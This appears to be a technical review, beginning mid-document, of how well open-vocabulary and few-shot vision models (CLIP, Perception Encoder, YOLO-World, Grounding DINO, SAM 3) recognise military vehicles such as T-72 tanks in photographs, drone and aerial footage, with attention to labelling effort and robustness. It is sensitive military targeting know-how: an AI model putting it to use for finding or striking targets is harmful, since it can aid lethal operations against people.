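| ResNet-50x4 | Original CLIP | 34.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | Original CLIP | 34.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIPA | 55.6% |
| ViT-H/14 | CLIPA | 65.2% |
| ViT-G/14 | CLIPA | 68.5% |
| ViT-B/14 | Perception Encoder | 70.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | Perception Encoder | 81.0% |
| ViT-G/14 | Perception Encoder | 88.5% |

Larger models score higher, but how a model was pretrained matters more. The largest CLIPA image encoder has 1.85 billion weights, six times as many as the smallest, and scores 12.9 points higher. The smallest Perception Encoder, whose image encoder has only 90 million weights, still beats the largest CLIPA model. The two larger Perception Encoders also work on bigger images than the CLIPA models of similar size, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of pretraining.

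Recall also depends on the wording of the prompts. In an earlier study of 13 of these types, *Visual prompt tuning and ensemble undersampling for one-shot vehicle classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2024) gave the original CLIP ViT-B/16 prompts such as "a photo of a M1A2" and measured an average recall of 24.3 percent. Adding the words "a military vehicle" raised it to 32.0 percent. With short descriptions of each vehicle's origin, role, gun, crew and size, written by ChatGPT, recall reached 47.7 percent.

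Rewording the prompts therefore doubled the score without any example images. This took no expertise in prompting, although some of the added text, such as the number of crew, describes things that a photograph of a closed vehicle cannot show. The classifier still misses more than half of the vehicles, so it is of little use, and switching to a better model improved the score more than rewording did.

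### Sixteen labelled pictures of each type

For the few-shot test, the team trained a linear probe on the CLIPA ViT-L/14 model, which had scored 55.6 percent, using 16 training pictures per type. The paper's abstract gives the result as 88.0 percent, but its results table gives 84.0 percent. The lower figure is probably right, because the text reports a gain of 28.4 points, which fits only the table. Full fine-tuning on the same pictures reached 93.3 percent.

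Training on a few pictures brought a middling model close to the best zero-shot model's 88.5 percent, or past it. Sampling error makes the comparison uncertain. TNO later used 477 test pictures from this collection, and a score near 88 percent on that many pictures has a margin of error of about three points either way. The team also ran each evaluation only once, so it is unclear how much the probe's result depends on which 16 pictures were in the training set.

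### Who does the work in each route

In the zero-shot route, Meta did most of the work. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on 2.3 billion images paired with text. To add video, the team used a captioning model to write captions for 22 million clips, after improving that model with captions of 265,000 videos that human raters had corrected. In trials of the training recipe, a ViT-L model processed 24 billion samples. The team published the trained models, so a user only has to download one and type the names of the 18 vehicles.

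The few-shot route requires someone to find and label 288 pictures for training and 72 for validation, which would take six hours at an assumed minute per picture. The labeller must be able to tell a T-72 from a T-90 but doesn't need to draw boxes. An engineer then runs the training, which passed over the 288 pictures 80 times. That is about 23,000 picture views, roughly a millionth of the 24 billion samples in Meta's trials. So few are enough only because the probe uses CLIPA, which had already been pretrained at large scale. Both routes rely on a backbone trained by someone else, and the labelled pictures make up for a weaker one.

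Testing CLIP requires labelled pictures with or without few-shot training. TNO used 477 pictures for testing and 360 for training and validation, so skipping the few-shot step would save about 43 percent of the labelling.

The routes therefore differ little in how much they depend on specialists, since one person who knows vehicles and one engineer could do the few-shot work in a few days. They differ more in the computing power they need on the device. The image encoder of the best Perception Encoder has 1.88 billion weights, more than four times as many as all of OWLv2, and OWLv2 is already awkward to run on a drone. The CLIPA model with the probe has 304 million.

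The routes also differ for vehicles that few people have photographed. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found that zero-shot accuracy on a concept rises roughly linearly as the number of examples in the pretraining data grows exponentially. If each further step in accuracy takes ten times as many pictures, zero-shot accuracy will be low for a vehicle that appeared last month, and a bigger model won't help much until many pictures of the vehicle are online. But sixteen pictures for few-shot training may be obtainable within days.

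### How robustness under snow was scored

Van Woerden and colleagues were mainly interested in partly hidden vehicles. They covered from 0 to 100 percent of each test picture with grey, in steps of 5, using five patterns. One moved a solid edge across the picture, as if the vehicle were emerging from behind a building. Another used six vertical bars, and a third blanked random cells of a grid. The other two used streaks to imitate rain and dots one to three pixels wide to imitate snow.

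To sum up each series of tests in one number, they used the normalised area under the curve, or NAUC:

NAUC = (1 / A₀) × (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ (Aᵢ + Aᵢ₊₁) / 2

Aᵢ is the accuracy at the i-th of n = 21 levels of covering, and A₀ is the accuracy on uncovered pictures. The sum adds up the average accuracy of each pair of neighbouring levels, and dividing it by n − 1 gives the mean accuracy over the whole range. Dividing that mean by A₀ gives the share of accuracy the model keeps, so a model that lost none would score 1, or 100 percent.

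In an invented example with three levels of covering, one model scores 60, 40 and 20 percent as the covering increases, for a mean of 40 percent and an NAUC of 0.67. Another scores 90, 45 and 15 percent, for a mean of about 49 percent and an NAUC of 0.54. The second model has the lower NAUC but names more vehicles correctly. A program that answered "T-72" to every picture would be right about 5.6 percent of the time at every level and would have a perfect NAUC.

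The score does allow comparison between models with equal clean accuracy. The original ResNet-50x4 and ViT-B/16 both named 34.8 percent of uncovered vehicles correctly, but under snow their NAUCs were 38.2 and 60.0 percent. The ResNet is a convolutional network, which starts by processing small neighbourhoods of a picture, and snow's scattered dots damage nearly all of them. The ViT is a transformer, which compares distant parts of the picture from its first layer.

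Fine patterns lowered every model's accuracy more than large patterns did. With 80 percent of the picture covered, the Perception Encoder ViT-L/14 lost 21.6 points under bars and 60.2 points under rain.

### Whether a few pictures make a model worse in snow

The study's main warning is that adapting a model can make it less robust. Under snow, CLIPA's NAUC fell from 54.0 percent zero-shot to 36.0 percent after the linear probe, and full fine-tuning raised it only to 44.5 percent. Van Woerden and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and accuracy on clean pictures.

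Much of the trade-off comes from dividing by the clean accuracy, A₀, as the paper partly acknowledges. Multiplying each NAUC by A₀ undoes the division and gives the mean accuracy across all snow levels.

| Model | Clean accuracy | NAUC under snow | Mean accuracy under snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPA ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30.0% |
| CLIPA ViT-L/14, linear probe | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30.2% |
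| CLIPA ViT-L/14, full fine-tuning | 93.3% | 44.5% | 41.5% |
| Perception Encoder ViT-G/14, zero-shot | 88.5% | 71.4% | 63.2% |

On average, the probe did not reduce accuracy. If clean accuracy was 88.0 percent, as the abstract reports, the probed model's mean would be 31.7 percent, slightly better than zero-shot. Under the other four patterns, it beat zero-shot by 5 to 20 points. The fully fine-tuned model had the highest mean of the three CLIPA versions under every pattern.

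In the average, however, the probe's large lead on clear pictures offsets a deficit in thicker snow. With snow covering 30 percent of the picture, the probed model named 43.1 percent of vehicles correctly and the zero-shot model 49.1 percent. A force that fights through the winter could keep both versions. One pass through the shared image encoder could feed both the probe and the text comparison, and the operator could switch to the text comparison in bad weather. TNO did not test this arrangement.

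Research on ordinary photographs gives more reason for caution. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) reported that fine-tuning a CLIP-type model lowers its accuracy on images unlike the new training data. *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (2024) reported that fine-tuning raised CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet from 68.3 to 80.7 percent but lowered its average accuracy on five collections of differently styled or harder images from 58.4 to 52.8 percent. This is a fall in accuracy itself, so it can't be the result of dividing one score by another. A model tuned on 16 pictures of green trucks could likewise lose accuracy on striped ones, and grey dots are a poor way to predict whether it would.

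On clean pictures, the best Perception Encoder is within a few points of the probed CLIPA model, but under snow its mean accuracy is about twice as high. Van Woerden and colleagues attribute this to better data and heavier distortion of the pretraining images. Bolya and colleagues also hid parts of some training images and trained the model to produce the same features as for the whole image, which is similar to training it on pictures partly obscured by snow. The TNO team didn't fine-tune any Perception Encoder, so it is unknown how much training on a few pictures would improve the best model.

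### Adding a vehicle the model was not trained on

Extra training can also make a model lose its open vocabulary. A linear probe has one output per type in its training set, so it cannot name a nineteenth vehicle until somebody supplies pictures of it. In their 2024 study, van Woerden and colleagues measured the same problem in visual prompt tuning, which keeps the text comparison. This method freezes CLIP's weights and trains a few extra input vectors in each layer of the image encoder. With 16 pictures per type, it reached 76 percent recall on the 13 vehicles, against 57 percent for a linear probe.

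They then tuned the model on 12 types and tested it on the thirteenth, leaving out each type in turn. Average recall on the 12 types used in tuning rose from 47.7 to 82.4 percent. On the left-out type it fell from 47.7 to 3.5 percent, because the tuned model almost always chose one of the 12 names used in tuning.

One photograph of the new vehicle type restored most of the lost performance, but only with the right training method. Repeating the photograph 16 times to balance the training set gave just 19.2 percent recall on the new type. The better method makes 16 copies of the model already tuned on 12 types. Each copy trains further on one picture of each familiar type and the one picture of the new type, so all types are equally represented. Averaging the similarity scores of all 16 copies gave 69.6 percent recall on the new type and 78.3 percent on the familiar ones.

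Adding a new vehicle this way takes only one new picture and no new labelling of the old ones. But the standard deviation for the new type was about 15 points, so some vehicles were recognised much better than others, and a unit adding just one would not know in advance how well the system would do on it.

### Footage from Ukraine

The 2025 results come from public photographs, most of them sharp and centred on the vehicle. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from TNO, points out that such pictures may have been in the models' pretraining data. If so, part of the 88.5 percent score could come from recalling familiar photographs and their captions, and the score for a new vehicle would be lower.

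The Perception Encoder ViT-L/14, which had scored 81.0 percent on the photographs, was also tested on 289 vehicle images cut from three public videos from Ukraine. The labels were broad categories, such as armoured personnel carrier or military truck, rather than exact vehicle models. The zero-shot classifier got 81 percent right in one video, 88 percent in another and 45 percent in the third, which had poor picture quality. These videos, too, could have been in the pretraining data. This spread, with the same model and labels, suggests that a single accuracy figure is a weak basis for deciding that a model needs no retraining.

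Alblas and colleagues' actual aim was to speed up testing. They used one vision-language model to group test images by similarity and a second to describe each group, so that an analyst could immediately see the conditions in which a classifier fails. The method sorted dog photographs with added snow, rain, blur and black bars into sensible groups. It mostly grouped images from the Ukrainian footage by which of the three videos they came from, and its description of the group with poor picture quality didn't mention the quality. The researchers concluded that the method can't yet replace human inspection but may help people inspect images faster.

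None of these experiments tested new paint. The closest to a decoy test was a small trial in the 2024 study, in which the model had to label images as a standard decoy, a car, a van or a utility vehicle. The set included no real military vehicles, so the trial didn't test whether the model could tell a decoy from a real one.

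## Ready-made detectors on military footage and aerial photographs

The TNO study tested only how well models could name the vehicle in a photograph that showed just one. Two tests from 2026 ran publicly available detectors, unmodified, on wider views in which a truck may be a few dozen pixels long. One used footage of people and vehicles from military sites, and the other used photographs taken at heights ranging from a low-flying drone's to a satellite's.

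### The STORE recordings

The European Defence Fund, the EU's programme for joint military research, pays for STORE, a project that is building a shared collection of images for recognition software. Liezenga and colleagues, from research institutes and defence companies in six countries, tested eight families of detectors on 3,316 frames from the collection. Seven were closed-set models, and the eighth was YOLO-World, the small open-vocabulary detector. The frames contain 5,414 labelled people and 5,269 labelled vehicles. The vehicles include T-62 and T-72 tanks, BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicles, self-propelled howitzers, and ordinary cars and vans. Trees or rain partly hide some of them.

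COCO has no category for tanks, so the team converted predictions in eight of its categories (bicycle, car, motorcycle, bus, truck, train, boat and airplane) to "vehicle". A detector that labelled a snow-covered T-72 as a boat was therefore still counted as correct. The list for the larger Objects365 dataset was longer and included hot-air balloons.

The team then trained each detector further on VisDrone, a public collection of about 10,000 drone pictures of Chinese cities and suburbs, and tested it again. The table gives AP at the 0.5 overlap threshold for some of the models.

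| Model | Air, as downloaded | Air, after VisDrone | Ground, as downloaded | Ground, after VisDrone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 (largest) | 13.6 | 16.5 | 25.3 | 14.7 |
| YOLO11 (largest) | 13.3 | 18.8 | 26.7 | 10.6 |
| YOLO-World | 15.8 | 19.2 | 28.3 | 14.6 |
| D-FINE | 16.9 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| RT-DETR (medium) | 17.5 | 27.1 | 26.9 | 18.9 |
| RT-DETR (large) | 18.7 | 25.8 | 29.7 | 21.9 |

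Over all frames, YOLO-World as downloaded scored 27.1, and the large RT-DETR, a closed-set model, scored 29.3. Both scores are low. Objects that a detector never reports add nothing to its AP, so a score near 16 could mean that it found 16 percent of the objects with no false alarms, or about a third of them with one false alarm for every correct report.

YOLO-World is built on YOLOv8 and beat it by two or three points from both viewpoints. The gain may not come from learning from text, because YOLO-World had also trained on more pictures, including Objects365. RT-DETR had trained on Objects365 too, without any text, and scored higher still. Liezenga and colleagues don't state which words they gave YOLO-World, and different words could have raised or lowered its score.

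An object's size in the image affected the results more than the choice of model. On objects at least 96 by 96 pixels, YOLO-World scored 55.2 on the stricter measure, AP@0.5:0.95. On objects under 32 by 32 pixels it scored 7.9, and no model passed 10 on small objects seen from the air. The detectors worked on images scaled to 640 by 640 pixels, so a truck 60 pixels long in a frame 1,920 pixels wide would have shrunk to 20 pixels.

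Some of the low scores result from how the test measures overlap. The human labellers drew boxes around whole tanks, including the gun barrel, while the models often left the barrel out. Suppose the labelled box is 14 units long and 5 high, and the model's box covers only the hull, 10 units long and 5 high. The overlap ratio is 50/70, or 0.71. The detection counts as correct at the 0.5 threshold, but it fails at the thresholds from 0.75 to 0.95, which are half of the ten in the stricter measure. A detector that found every tank this way would score at most 50 on that measure, although the missing barrel would matter little to a drone crew. Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that what counts as reasonable performance in the field is an open question.

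### A test with one class of vehicle

Merging all vehicles into one class made it possible to test models trained on civilian pictures. But a detector that found every T-72 and every delivery van would have scored 100 for vehicles even if it couldn't tell them apart. The study therefore doesn't show whether YOLO-World could find a new type of vehicle by name, which is the main thing an open-vocabulary model offers, or whether it could separate military traffic from civilian. Liezenga and colleagues accept this limit and note that a human operator would have to judge how threatening each reported vehicle is.

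On the simpler task of detecting that a vehicle is present, the study's open-vocabulary model had no advantage over a closed-set model with comparable training data.

The lower aerial scores in the table could reflect the viewpoint, the place or the weather, and these effects can't be separated using these recordings. All 2,662 ground frames, from 67 videos, come from near Kongsberg in Norway, where there was snow. All 654 aerial frames, from 13 videos, come from Fontevraud in France, where the weather was milder with some rain. Four fifths of the frames are Norwegian, so the overall scores mostly measure performance on footage from ground cameras in a Nordic landscape.

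Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. Their results fit that conclusion, since the low scores leave room for improvement. But they did not train any model on military images, so the results don't show whether doing so would raise the scores, by how much, or how many images it would take. The team could test this by training on some of the recordings and testing on the others. They would have to split the data by video, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and 13 aerial videos from a single site leave little to split. They plan to train on the STORE data in later work.

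The study's only training comparison uses VisDrone, which contains cars, vans, trucks and buses but no tanks. Training on it raised the medium RT-DETR's aerial score from 17.5 to 27.1. Familiarity with the view from above apparently helped even though the vehicles were civilian. A force needs training on aerial views only once, because the view from a drone doesn't change when the enemy repaints its vehicles. This training can also be done in peacetime with civilian pictures that others have already labelled.

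The same training lowered YOLO-World's score on ground-level images from 28.3 to 14.6. Its score on large objects at the stricter measure dropped from 55.2 to 33.0. VisDrone's pictures show mostly small objects from above, and a model trained on them for 100 passes loses some of its earlier ability to detect objects in close, side-on views. An army with both drones and vehicle cameras would need to test and update two versions of the model.

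### Eighty names at once

In *Locate Anything on Earth* (2024), Pan, Liu and colleagues assembled the LAE-80C test from held-out parts of several public collections of aerial photographs. It has 80 categories, including dams, tennis courts, cement mixers and tugboats. Tsourveloudis used a version with 3,592 images and 86,558 labelled objects to test five open-vocabulary detectors trained almost entirely on photographs taken at ground level.

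OWLv2 did best, with an F1 of 0.28. In an average test photograph, it found six of about 24 labelled objects and raised 13 false alarms, so roughly two in three of its detections were wrong. Tsourveloudis thinks this accuracy might be acceptable in search and rescue, where people can check the alarms and missing a survivor is worse than a false alarm, but he rules it out for a system that acts alone.

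The other models reported far fewer objects. LLMDet, which adds a large language model's descriptions to the Grounding DINO design, had an F1 of 0.125. YOLO-World found 1,269 of the objects, or 1.5 percent, for an F1 of 0.028. It did much better on the STORE recordings, where it only had to tell people from vehicles.

Tsourveloudis tested how the list of words given to Grounding DINO affects the result. In one run he gave it all 80 category names for every image. In the others he gave it only the names of the categories in that image, 3.2 on average.

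| Words given to Grounding DINO | Correct | False | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 names | 218 | 1,748 | 0.111 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Names present, together | 2,650 | 1,151 | 0.697 | 0.031 | 0.059 |
| Names present, with synonyms | 2,244 | 1,327 | 0.628 | 0.026 | 0.050 |
| Names present, one at a time | 3,409 | 2,233 | 0.604 | 0.039 | 0.074 |
| Names present, with "Aerial view of" | 2,014 | 160 | 0.926 | 0.023 | 0.045 |

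With the phrase "Aerial view of" in the prompt, the model detected very little, but almost all of its detections were correct. Tsourveloudis suggests that internet captions rarely contain the phrase, so the text encoder produces a weak vector for it.

Searching for one name at a time worked best, but the model has to run once per name. Grounding DINO processed 3.2 images a second in his comparison, so searching for 80 names would take 25 seconds per image. Searching for three would take about one second, which might be fast enough for a slow drone over a quiet road.

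Pan and colleagues also point out that Grounding DINO's text encoder accepts at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and all the names on a list have to fit because the model processes them as a single text. At roughly three tokens per name, including the separator, 80 names use about 240 tokens. A force with 200 vehicle types on its recognition list would have to search for them in several batches. YOLO-World doesn't have this problem because it turns each name into its own vector beforehand.

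### Confusion between names or poor recognition from above

Tsourveloudis concludes that confusion between names is the main obstacle, since F1 rose about fifteenfold once the model had only the relevant names. If he is right, a crew could fix the problem by keeping its word list short, without training a model.

Some of the 80 names are confusing. The list contains both "vehicle" and "small car", and it separates an oil tanker from a liquid cargo ship. It also separates working chimneys from "unworking" ones, so the model has to use smoke to tell them apart. Tsourveloudis groups "passenger car" with the road vehicles, but xView, the dataset the name comes from, lists it between "railway vehicle" and "cargo car", so it probably means a railway carriage.

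The test also makes the problem worse by combining collections that label the same objects differently. DIOR labels all cars and trucks "vehicle", while FAIR1M uses "small car", "van" and "cargo truck". When the model is given all 80 names and reports a "small car" in a DIOR picture, the answer counts as wrong even if the box sits on a small car. Part of the fifteenfold rise may therefore come from removing answers that were correct in plain English. A drone crew looking for supply trucks wouldn't mind whether the software wrote "truck" or "cargo truck".

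But confusion between names can't explain most of the failure. With all 80 names, Grounding DINO missed 86,340 objects. Removing the irrelevant names and searching for the rest one at a time recovered 3,191 of them, under 4 percent, and left 83,149 undetected. Even with no false alarms in these searches, its F1 would have stayed below 0.08 because its recall was so low.

The short lists also make the model look more accurate than it is. It searched only for things that were in the picture, so it could not falsely report a truck on an empty road. A patrol drone spends most of its time over places without targets, and this test doesn't measure false alarms there.

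The test's filtering may explain some of the low recall. It discarded boxes that scored below 0.35 before applying its final cut-off of 0.1, so the model may have detected many objects but scored them too low to count. It also deleted any box that overlapped a higher-scoring box of the same category by more than a tenth, which would remove some correct boxes around neighbouring cars in a full car park. But the test was lenient about position, and counted a box if it covered 70 percent of the object, however much else it covered.

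The result is just as bad when measured by average precision, which does not require choosing a threshold. Pan and colleagues tested a smaller version of Grounding DINO, trained on everyday photographs, on the 80 categories and measured an average precision of 0.1. A badly chosen threshold is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the poor result.

The length of the list alone probably isn't the cause either. COCO also has 80 categories, and Grounding DINO scored 52.5 there without having trained on it. COCO's category names overlap less, so Tsourveloudis's explanation could still be right, but its photographs also show things from the side, as people see them. He mentions this difference in viewpoint himself when he discusses the failure of his prompts. Models trained on ground-level pictures rely on features such as wheels and façades, which aren't visible from directly overhead.

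Other tests also suggest that recognition fails even when the names are simple. All vehicles in the STORE recordings had one name, and every model still failed on small objects seen from the air. Chhipa, De and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors*, gave OWL-ViT (the predecessor of OWLv2), YOLO-World and Grounding DINO only the names of categories present in each picture. The models still lost accuracy on everyday objects shown in bad weather or as paintings, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. So an unfamiliar look can be enough to cause failure, even when the model has a short list of correct names.

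The most likely explanation for Tsourveloudis's result is that the model can make few detections because it was trained on few images taken from above, and that long, overlapping lists of names suppress even those. He could test this by counting every box that landed on a labelled object, whatever name the model gave it. If most objects had a box, he would be right about confusion between names.

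His results also varied greatly by dataset. LLMDet reached an F1 of 0.53 on DIOR, whose images tend to show one main object at moderate density. He reports 0.12 for FAIR1M, which has crowded scenes and many similar object types. A unit that tested a detector on clear, uncrowded pictures would greatly overestimate how well it would work over a vehicle depot.

### Training on aerial photographs in advance

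Detectors trained on aerial photographs do better, as expected if the overhead view is the main problem. Pan and colleagues built a dataset called LAE-1M by combining eight labelled collections of aerial and satellite images with four sets labelled by software. It has about a million labelled objects in some 1,600 categories. They trained several detectors on it, including their own design, LAE-DINO, which resembles Grounding DINO. Because the list of category names is so long, they showed each model only 60 names at a time during training.

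| Model | Training pictures | AP@0.5 on DIOR | AP@0.5:0.95 on LAE-80C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | Everyday photographs | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Grounding DINO | LAE-1M | 83.6 | 17.7 |
| LAE-DINO | LAE-1M | 85.5 | 20.2 |

Most of the improvement came from changing the training pictures, which raised the score on the 80 categories by 17.6 points. Changing the model's design added another 2.5. The result shows that a detector of this type can work with 80 overlapping names, although the training may have taught the models these particular names along with the view from above.

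The models' training data already covered those names. LAE-1M includes training pictures from DIOR, DOTA, FAIR1M and xView, and the 80 test categories come from the same collections. When a user types "storage tank" or "overpass", the detector can find it without new labelling because other people drew boxes around those objects years ago.

Pan and colleagues used a sample of the roughly 2.4 million boxes in the eight hand-labelled collections. At an assumed ten seconds per box, drawing all 2.4 million would take about 6,700 hours, or more than three years' work for one person. Software produced the remaining labels, about 100,000. One program outlined regions in unlabelled pictures, a vision-language model predicted what each region showed, and simple rules removed the poor predictions. Training the detector took only about 48 hours of graphics-processor time.

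Further results from the same study suggest that labelled pictures used in earlier training and those used in fine-tuning can replace each other. When LAE-DINO was fine-tuned on all of DIOR's training pictures, the earlier aerial training hardly mattered. The model scored 92.2 if it had first trained on LAE-1M and 92.0 if it had first trained on everyday photographs. Pan and colleagues also fine-tuned on half and on a quarter of DIOR, reached 89.1 and 85.6, and concluded that a small amount of data is enough. However, LAE-DINO had already scored 85.5 without any fine-tuning, so the quarter added almost nothing. Its earlier training had included DIOR pictures, which left little to learn from a few more.

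A stricter test is to leave some categories out of training. In *VK-Det*, Yao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at China's National University of Defense Technology trained a detector on 16 of DIOR's 20 categories and removed every training picture that contained one of the other four. They did the same with DOTA, training on 11 categories and holding back four.

The method gets its information about the missing categories from RemoteCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to aerial and satellite images. The detector first learns to imitate the vectors that RemoteCLIP produces for parts of a picture. The software then collects the parts that match none of the labelled categories, sorts them into 20 unnamed groups of similar appearance, and trains the detector to tell the groups apart. When a user types a new word, the software finds the group whose average vector is closest to the word's vector and searches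 for objects in that group.

The detector scored 64.4 on DIOR and 62.0 on DOTA for the labelled categories, measured as AP at the 0.5 threshold, and 30.1 and 23.3 for the held-back ones. An older method trained on the same pictures scored only 7.1 and 3.4 on the held-back categories, so good design makes a difference. Still, the detector scored less than half as well on categories it was given only by name as on those people had labelled. The held-back categories were new to the detector, but RemoteCLIP had already been trained on aerial images, which may have included the same kinds of object.

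For most purposes, then, someone has already done the retraining, once and in advance. That helps a force looking for bridges, ships or storage tanks. It helps much less with a type of vehicle that appears in no public dataset, and the makers of these datasets had little reason to label armoured vehicles by type.

### Military vehicles and aircraft from above

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that harder case in *Beyond Open Vocabulary*. They trained a detector, RS-MPOD, on LAE-1M and tested it on datasets not used in training. Two of these contain military vehicles and military aircraft, divided into closely related types. Like some detectors mentioned earlier, RS-MPOD accepts labelled example objects as well as names. It averages the examples' vectors and uses that average in place of the name. The scores are AP at the 0.5 threshold, and the last column shows results on VisDrone's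 drone pictures of cities.

| Model and prompt | Military vehicles | Military aircraft | City drone pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAE-DINO, names | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| RS-MPOD, names | 1.0 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| RS-MPOD, 32 examples per category | 22.0 | 11.2 | 5.5 |
| RS-MPOD, names and examples | 19.5 | 6.7 | 4.6 |

LAE-DINO scored 85.5 on the familiar categories of DIOR and 4.6 on military vehicles. Training on aerial images had enabled it to recognize vehicles from above, but not to match them to the names of military types.

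The middle rows allow a cleaner comparison than any in Tsourveloudis's study because only the prompt changes. On military vehicles, prompting with 32 examples raised the score from 1.0 to 22.0. Names were clearly a large part of the problem there, and adding them to the examples made the results slightly worse. This partly supports Tsourveloudis's explanation, at least for specialised types and a model that has already learned the view from above. On the city drone pictures, the examples raised the score only from 3.8 to 5.5, which suggests that the detector could hardly make out the objects. LAE-1M consists largely of satellite and high-altitude images, whereas a drone flying over a street photographs cars at an angle.

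A score of 22 is still too low to rely on. On ordinary categories, examples worked less well than names. On DIOR, RS-MPOD scored 81.3 with names and 76.2 with 32 examples. It scored 65.5 with one example and 76.4 with eight, and adding more brought no further gain. Yang and colleagues explain that one picture can't show how much the objects in a category vary.

Adding a type this way is useful to an army because it needs no training run. Someone who can tell the types apart still has to draw a box around each example in aerial images, and there may not yet be 32 examples of a vehicle that reached the front last month.

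## Learning a new object type from a few pictures

When no phrase identifies a new vehicle, an operator can show the model pictures of it, as with the aerial detector RS-MPOD. The pictures can serve as a prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, or as training data for a small classifier or the detector itself. These methods also differ in what a person must supply.

### Marking one example in the picture

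In November 2025 Meta released SAM 3, a model with about 850 million weights that outlines every object matching a prompt and tracks it through a video. The prompt can be a short noun phrase such as "striped cat", a box around an example, or both (Carion, Gustafson et al., 2025, *SAM 3*). The model's image encoder is a Perception Encoder, from the family that did best at naming military vehicles in TNO's test.

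When a user draws a box around one truck, the software combines the image features inside the box with the box's position and a label marking the example as wanted or unwanted. A small network turns these into vectors, which the model handles like the words of a text prompt. The model then searches the whole picture for matching objects, with no change to its weights. An unwanted example makes the model drop similar objects, so a user can correct false alarms as well as misses.

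SAM 3 also estimates separately whether the picture contains the object at all:

P(region matches) = P(object is in the picture) × P(region matches, if the object is in the picture)

Suppose a tent looks 70 percent likely to be the truck if a truck is in view, but the model puts the chance of any truck being in view at 10 percent. The tent's final score is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, which is too low to raise an alarm. This should help over empty roads, where a detector that scores each region separately can raise many false alarms.

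Carion and colleagues tested how well the model works from an example by giving it a box around one labelled object, chosen at random, and scoring only pictures that contained the object. They compared it with T-Rex2, a 2024 detector that also accepts example boxes. The table gives average precision.

| Test collection | SAM 3, words | SAM 3, one example | T-Rex2, one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday objects) | 58.8 | 76.8 | 58.5 |
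| LVIS (1,203 categories) | 54.7 | 76.0 | 65.8 |
| ODinW13 (13 varied collections) | 63.1 | 82.2 | 61.8 |

One example box therefore raised the score about 20 points above what words alone achieved. But the example came from the test picture, so it shared the lighting, camera and often the angle of the objects the model had to find. If the marked object counted towards the score, the box also gave the model the answer in every picture with a single object.

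This kind of prompt only works once somebody has found one truck in the frame. It would help that person mark the rest of a convoy, but it would not find the first truck on a long road. Searching new footage requires examples from other pictures, which is harder, and RS-MPOD's scores come from searches of this kind. YOLOE, a fast detector in the YOLO family, also accepts examples.

### Class averages and small classifiers

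The simplest way to carry examples over is to average them, as RS-MPOD does. Each of K labelled examples gives a vector x, and the class is represented by

p = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_K) / K

The software computes the cosine similarity between p and the vector of every region in a new picture, and reports the regions that score above a threshold. The weights stay fixed. A person supplies the K boxes and chooses the threshold.

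An average works poorly when a class has two very different looks. In an invented example with vectors of two numbers, green trucks lie at (1, 0) and striped trucks at (0, 1), so their average is (0.5, 0.5). Each kind of truck has a similarity of 0.71 to that average, but a striped market stall at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.99, so the software would report the stall before any truck. Storing a separate vector for each paint scheme solves this case, because each truck then scores 1 and the stall only 0.8. But somebody must notice that the class has split in two.

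An average also contains no information about what the object is not. *Adapting Frozen Promptable Segmenters to User-Defined Taxonomies via Few-Shot Proposal Learning* (Islam and Miller, 2026) adds that information with a small classifier. The system, built at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, uses SAM 2.1, an earlier Meta model that outlines objects without naming them, and leaves its weights fixed. For each outlined region, it takes a vector of 512 numbers. A region becomes an example of an object's class if it overlaps that labelled object by at least half, and an example of background if it overlaps every labelled object by less than a tenth.

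The classifier then learns one weight per number for each class and for background. Three vehicle types require about 2,000 weights, and a computer can fit them in seconds after each new picture is labelled. The person has to label every relevant object in each picture because the software treats an unlabelled truck as background.

Islam and Miller tested the system mostly on everyday photographs and microscope images. The hardest case was naming eight cell lines that look alike. SAM 3 was given the correct outlines and had to supply only the names, but its agreement with the true labels was 0.038 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The small classifier reached 0.754 after 60 labelled images. SAM 3 also fell to chance when only the names were changed, which would not affect the classifier's score because it never uses them.

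Distinguishing the cells is more like telling a T-72 from a T-90 than finding a truck. SAM 3 was hard to beat when its vocabulary already covered the distinction, so Islam and Miller used the labelled pictures to choose between the two methods for each class.

In the same experiments, SAM 3 found cell nuclei when prompted with "bright spots" but almost none when prompted with "nucleus". The choice of a good phrase can be this arbitrary, and finding out which one worked required labelled pictures. A unit that labels pictures to test its phrases could therefore use some of them to fit a classifier, with almost no extra work. Each labelled picture improves the classifier, while the operator learns from a failed phrase only to try another.

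### Fine-tuning and the Roboflow100-VL benchmark

Engineers who fine-tune a detector can adjust all of its weights or add small sets of new ones, called adapters, and train only those. *How Does SAM-3 Adapt?* (2026) compared both approaches on five datasets, most of them medical. Fine-tuning improved SAM 3 on all five, and adapters often matched full fine-tuning, although full fine-tuning did best on overhead images of land cover. Adapters reduce computing and storage, but a person still has to label the training images.

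SAM 3 may also lose some of its general ability when tuned, as CLIP did in TNO's tests. *Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images* (2026) warns of this risk, particularly when engineers train all the weights.

*Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models learn from a few pictures, using 100 detection datasets from Roboflow Universe, a website where people share labelled images. The datasets contain 164,149 images and 564 classes, from weeds and X-rays to machine parts. The team spent 1,693 hours labelling, reviewing and preparing them. It removed datasets of common objects and looked for class names that mean little without context, such as acronyms and scientific terms. Vehicle designations such as BMP-1 also mean little without context.

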